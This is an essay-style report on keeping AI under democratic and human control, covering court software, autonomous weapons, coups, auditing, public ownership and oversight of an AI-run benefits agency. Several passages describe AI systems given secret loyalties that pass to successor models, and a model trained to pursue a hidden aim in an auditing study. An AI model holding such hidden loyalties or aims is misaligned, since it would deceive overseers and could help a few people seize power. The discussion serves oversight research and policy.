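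The same 2022 document encourages courts to develop software that flags rulings that depart from the usual standard. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) explains how such software can weaken the rule. When a draft judgment differs from earlier ones, the software raises an alert, and the judge must justify the difference to the court's leaders before going on. A judge who agrees with the software can finish at once, so agreeing is easier. Judges at one court in Jiangsu called their system "multiple-choice justice".

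Few judges in China can avoid such systems. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Stephen Chen quotes a Supreme People's Court official who said that the court's network reaches the desk of every working judge. Fieldwork described in the University of Cologne's *Smart Courts Smart Governance Series* found that prosecutors struggled to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it.

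Consistency is a benefit, since two people who commit the same theft should get similar sentences. Courts could keep much of that consistency without pressing judges to conform if the software showed its comparison only after a judge had drafted a ruling, and if court leaders also reviewed a random sample of the rulings that raised no alert.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no inspections, and it did not cover AI that might warn a president of incoming missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A leader who had a few minutes to decide, and no officer who knew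 the system's weaknesses, would find it much harder to doubt its warning.

Governments have made less progress on other weapons. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that more than 100 states wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. According to Bot Mutiny, the parties agreed only to draw up an instrument by consensus, and it may not be legally binding.

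The states that want a ban on autonomous weapons could write their own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they feared a Russian attack. Armies give up a weapon most readily when they do not expect to need it, and an army that expects its enemy's drones to react in milliseconds may feel a strong need for autonomous weapons.

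### When "human control" means control by a few

The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so human control of that decision already means control by one human. If a dictator commanded every AI system in a country, all of the country's decisions would be under human control in the same sense, but nearly all of its people would be powerless.

Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they might pass on when they help train their successors. Or a small group could get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone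 else's at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design.

A plot could be much easier to keep secret if it needed fewer human helpers. If it needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid their systems to help anyone, including the developers' own executives, seize power, that outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several parties share access to the most powerful capabilities. Sharing access conflicts with efforts to limit how many people can use dangerous AI, but a legislature, a supreme court and an opposition party could each use a powerful model under supervision without the public being able to download it.

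The danger depends heavily on how far armies and police forces are automated. As long as they consist mostly of people, plotters with brilliant AI advisers still need help from people who could refuse.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Automated soldiers could also refuse illegal orders, if their developers designed them to. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They call an agent that would commit crimes for its user an "AI henchman". The threat of prison gives human henchmen a reason to refuse, but an AI has no such reason unless someone builds one in.

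O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. An agent could have a legal duty not to destroy evidence, but no right to own property or sue. They think these duties matter most for agents that work for the government, because such agents could use the state's power to search, arrest and punish.

A limited version already exists in the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not every specialised one, and an army might well order a specialised model.

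Law can also be used to seize power. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI might have judged the act invalid because the vote followed arrests and intimidation, but it would then have been deciding for itself which government was legitimate. Letting an AI make such judgements freely is a danger of its own, but if it never made them, it would obey any ruler who controlled the legislature.

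A user could also lie to the agent. A general who wants it to fire on a peaceful crowd could say the crowd is armed, and the agent may have no other source of information. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would therefore work best against orders that are illegal whatever the facts, such as an order to cancel an election, and worst in street fighting, where the facts are often unclear. Even so, a plotter who could rely on AI only for lawful tasks would again need human accomplices for the unlawful ones.

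### Evaluators and auditors

Rules about how AI should behave are of little use unless somebody outside the company that makes it can check that it follows them, and that depends heavily on how much access they have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as a customer does, failed.

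Evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees could do what the first three teams did. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and normally moves them after seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The regulator can order a plant to close, but an evaluator whom an AI company has invited in, as Anthropic invited METR, cannot stop anything, and the company can decide what the public learns.

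Who pays the auditor matters too. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on soot and dust, but the true figure was 59%. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could assign evaluators to AI companies in the same way, but only a few organisations have the skills, and many of their staff used to work for those companies or hope to.

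Britain wants to make outside checks an international norm. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
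- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The second and third guardrails require only steps that companies could take now.

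The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement among its members would cover nearly all the leading developers. But the G20 cannot enforce its decisions. Its leaders promised in 2009 to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, but in 2022 the world's governments spent more than $1 trillion subsidising the use of fossil fuels. Britain intends to seek the international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids driving companies abroad, but Britain will have to persuade other countries to accept checks that its own law does not require.

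### Ownership, dividends and public computing

People can insist on such checks only if those in power need something from them. Once AI does most of the work, people might still have leverage if they own a share of the machines.

Alaska shows how a public dividend can work and how a government can weaken it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of its oil income. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017 because the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget like any other spending.

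Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying people from taxes on AI may only move the problem. If people come to live on state payments, the state gains power over them, so their safety depends on the government continuing to serve them.

Giving people shares directly would avoid some of this dependence. Russia tried this in 1992, when it began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed money immediately, and a small number of businessmen ended up controlling the largest companies. A law could prevent citizens from selling their AI shares, perhaps by placing the shares in a trust. The trustees would cast the votes, so citizens would have to elect them separately from the government. Otherwise, the government would control the companies through the trustees.

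Public stakes would also have to be large. A fund that replaced a $50,000 wage for each of America's roughly 160 million workers would need to pay out $8 trillion a year, about twice the profits of all American companies in 2024. Dividends could replace wages only after AI had made companies far more profitable, and by then people might have lost the leverage to demand them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) addresses this timing problem by proposing that AI companies promise now to give away a share of any profits above an enormous threshold. The expected cost of that promise is low while such profits seem unlikely. The promise would need to be a binding contract, because companies would be extremely tempted to break it if the profits arrived.

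Public computing would make governments less dependent on AI companies. A finance ministry that runs its own AI on its own machines can check a company's forecasts without relying on that company's system. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 in Memphis that year. A public system of Isambard's size can help researchers examine AI models and help officials check advice, but it would be too small to replace the private AI that a government depended on for everything else.

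### Advisers, representatives and citizens' assemblies

Shareholders and citizens still need to understand what they are voting on. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep pace with other AI systems. A tenant's delegate could read a 900-page housing bill overnight, tell her that one clause would make it easier for her landlord to evict her, and send her objection to the committee.

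The landlord would have an AI delegate too, and probably a better one. If stronger systems win more arguments, people who can afford better delegates would have more influence. A state could provide every citizen with a good delegate, as many countries provide lawyers for defendants who cannot afford them. The law could also require a delegate to serve only its user, as a lawyer must serve a client, so that the company supplying it could not use it to promote the company's own views.

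Delegates could also overwhelm the officials who are supposed to listen. When the American communications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Officials would need to verify that each delegate represented a real person who had approved the message.

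Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose ordinary people by lot, give them time and expert evidence, and ask for recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed by 66% to 34% the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate assembly's 149 proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened many others. An assembly therefore has power only if its recommendations go to a referendum or to a vote that politicians cannot avoid.

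AI might help large groups deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested a system that reads people's opinions on a divisive question and drafts a statement they might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage is modest, but the system can serve thousands of groups at once. Whoever trains the system also gains some influence over what people come to regard as common ground, so the groups should be free to reject its drafts and write their own.

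### Delegation that expires

People will sometimes delegate a decision to AI and regret it. If the delegation has an end date, those who want to continue it have to make the case for doing so.

The English parliament used this method against its kings after 1689. The Mutiny Act, which let the army discipline its soldiers, lasted only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted a standing army had to keep calling parliament. Britain's armed forces still need a new act every five years.

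Renewing a power can also become routine, even when the law sets an end date. The US Congress set 2005 as the end date for the part of the Patriot Act that the government later used to collect records of Americans' phone calls. Congress then extended that part repeatedly until it lapsed in 2020. Legislators find it hard to let a power expire when officials warn that people will die without it, and they would have an even stronger reason to renew an AI system's authority to run hospitals.

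People have no real choice about renewing a delegation to AI if nobody else can do the work any more. Suppose an office loses 10% of its experienced staff each year and trains no replacements. After two years it still has 81% of them, but after ten years only 35%. A ten-year delegation would come up for renewal when about two thirds of the people who could take over had gone. Short terms help, and so does regular practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 1990s, but resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

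Practice costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something fails, so managers will be tempted to cut it. A law could make renewal depend on the organisation keeping its essential services going for a week with the AI switched off.

### Designing oversight for an AI-run benefits agency

A benefits agency is a useful test of these ideas because its mistakes hurt people quickly and most people might one day live on its payments. Suppose an AI system handles a million claims for unemployment benefit each year. It recommends refusing 200,000, and 6,000 of those recommendations are wrong. The agency requires a case handler to approve each refusal before it takes effect.

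If a proper review takes half an hour, the agency needs about 63 full-time case handlers. The government pays for ten, which leaves under five minutes for each file. If they catch one mistake in five, 4,800 wrong refusals go out each year. If a quarter of those claimants appeal and win, the other 3,600 never get money they are owed. Michigan's experience suggests such a review could easily miss too many mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system there accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state later found that 93% of the accusations the system had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of those where staff had been involved.

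Software can also influence the handlers without counting as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of how the Act applies to such tools.

| What the tool does | How the Commission classifies it | How it could sway a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends granting or refusing a benefit | High-risk | The handler may simply agree |
| Flags claims for a fraud check | High-risk | It determines whom the staff suspect |
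| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports | A handler in a hurry may read only the summary |
| Chooses who will assess a claim | Outside the high-risk category | It could send a claim to a stricter official |

A better design would have staff decide 2,000 randomly chosen refusals afresh each year, without seeing the AI's answer. At half an hour each, this would take less than one full-time job. Staff should find about 48 mistakes, which is enough to notice if the error rate doubled. But a fault that affected only 300 people, such as fishermen with irregular seasons, would appear about three times in the sample and look like chance. The agency would need a union or charity that sees many such claims to notice the pattern, and the agency would need a duty to answer that group's complaints.

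The agency also needs to be able to stop the system. If a claim takes a person an hour, a million claims need 625 staff, so switching the AI off would leave most claimants without money. No manager would do that on suspicion alone. The agency could automatically continue existing payments for 60 days after a shutdown while staff restored an earlier version. It could also have about 31 people handle 5% of all claims from start to finish, so that some staff still know how to do the work.

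Checking an AI's decisions against its instructions would not catch a bad rule. From 2015 the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on the assumption that they had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. The software did what the government wanted, so such a check would have found nothing wrong. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law, but the government did not concede this in court until 2019. A law-following AI that could read the lawyers' advice might have refused to send the demands.

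Somebody should therefore examine the rules before the system applies them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online essay, favours Ben Green's suggestion that an agency justify its system with evidence and then submit it to democratic review and approval. For the benefits agency, a panel of citizens chosen by lot, including claimants, could have the power to suspend a new rule for 90 days. It would need its own advisers and an AI system from a different supplier. Otherwise, its only information about the rule would come from the agency that wrote it.

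A government with enough votes in parliament could still abolish the panel, the random checks and the end date. Voters could punish it at the next election, but by then many of them might depend on the agency for their income.
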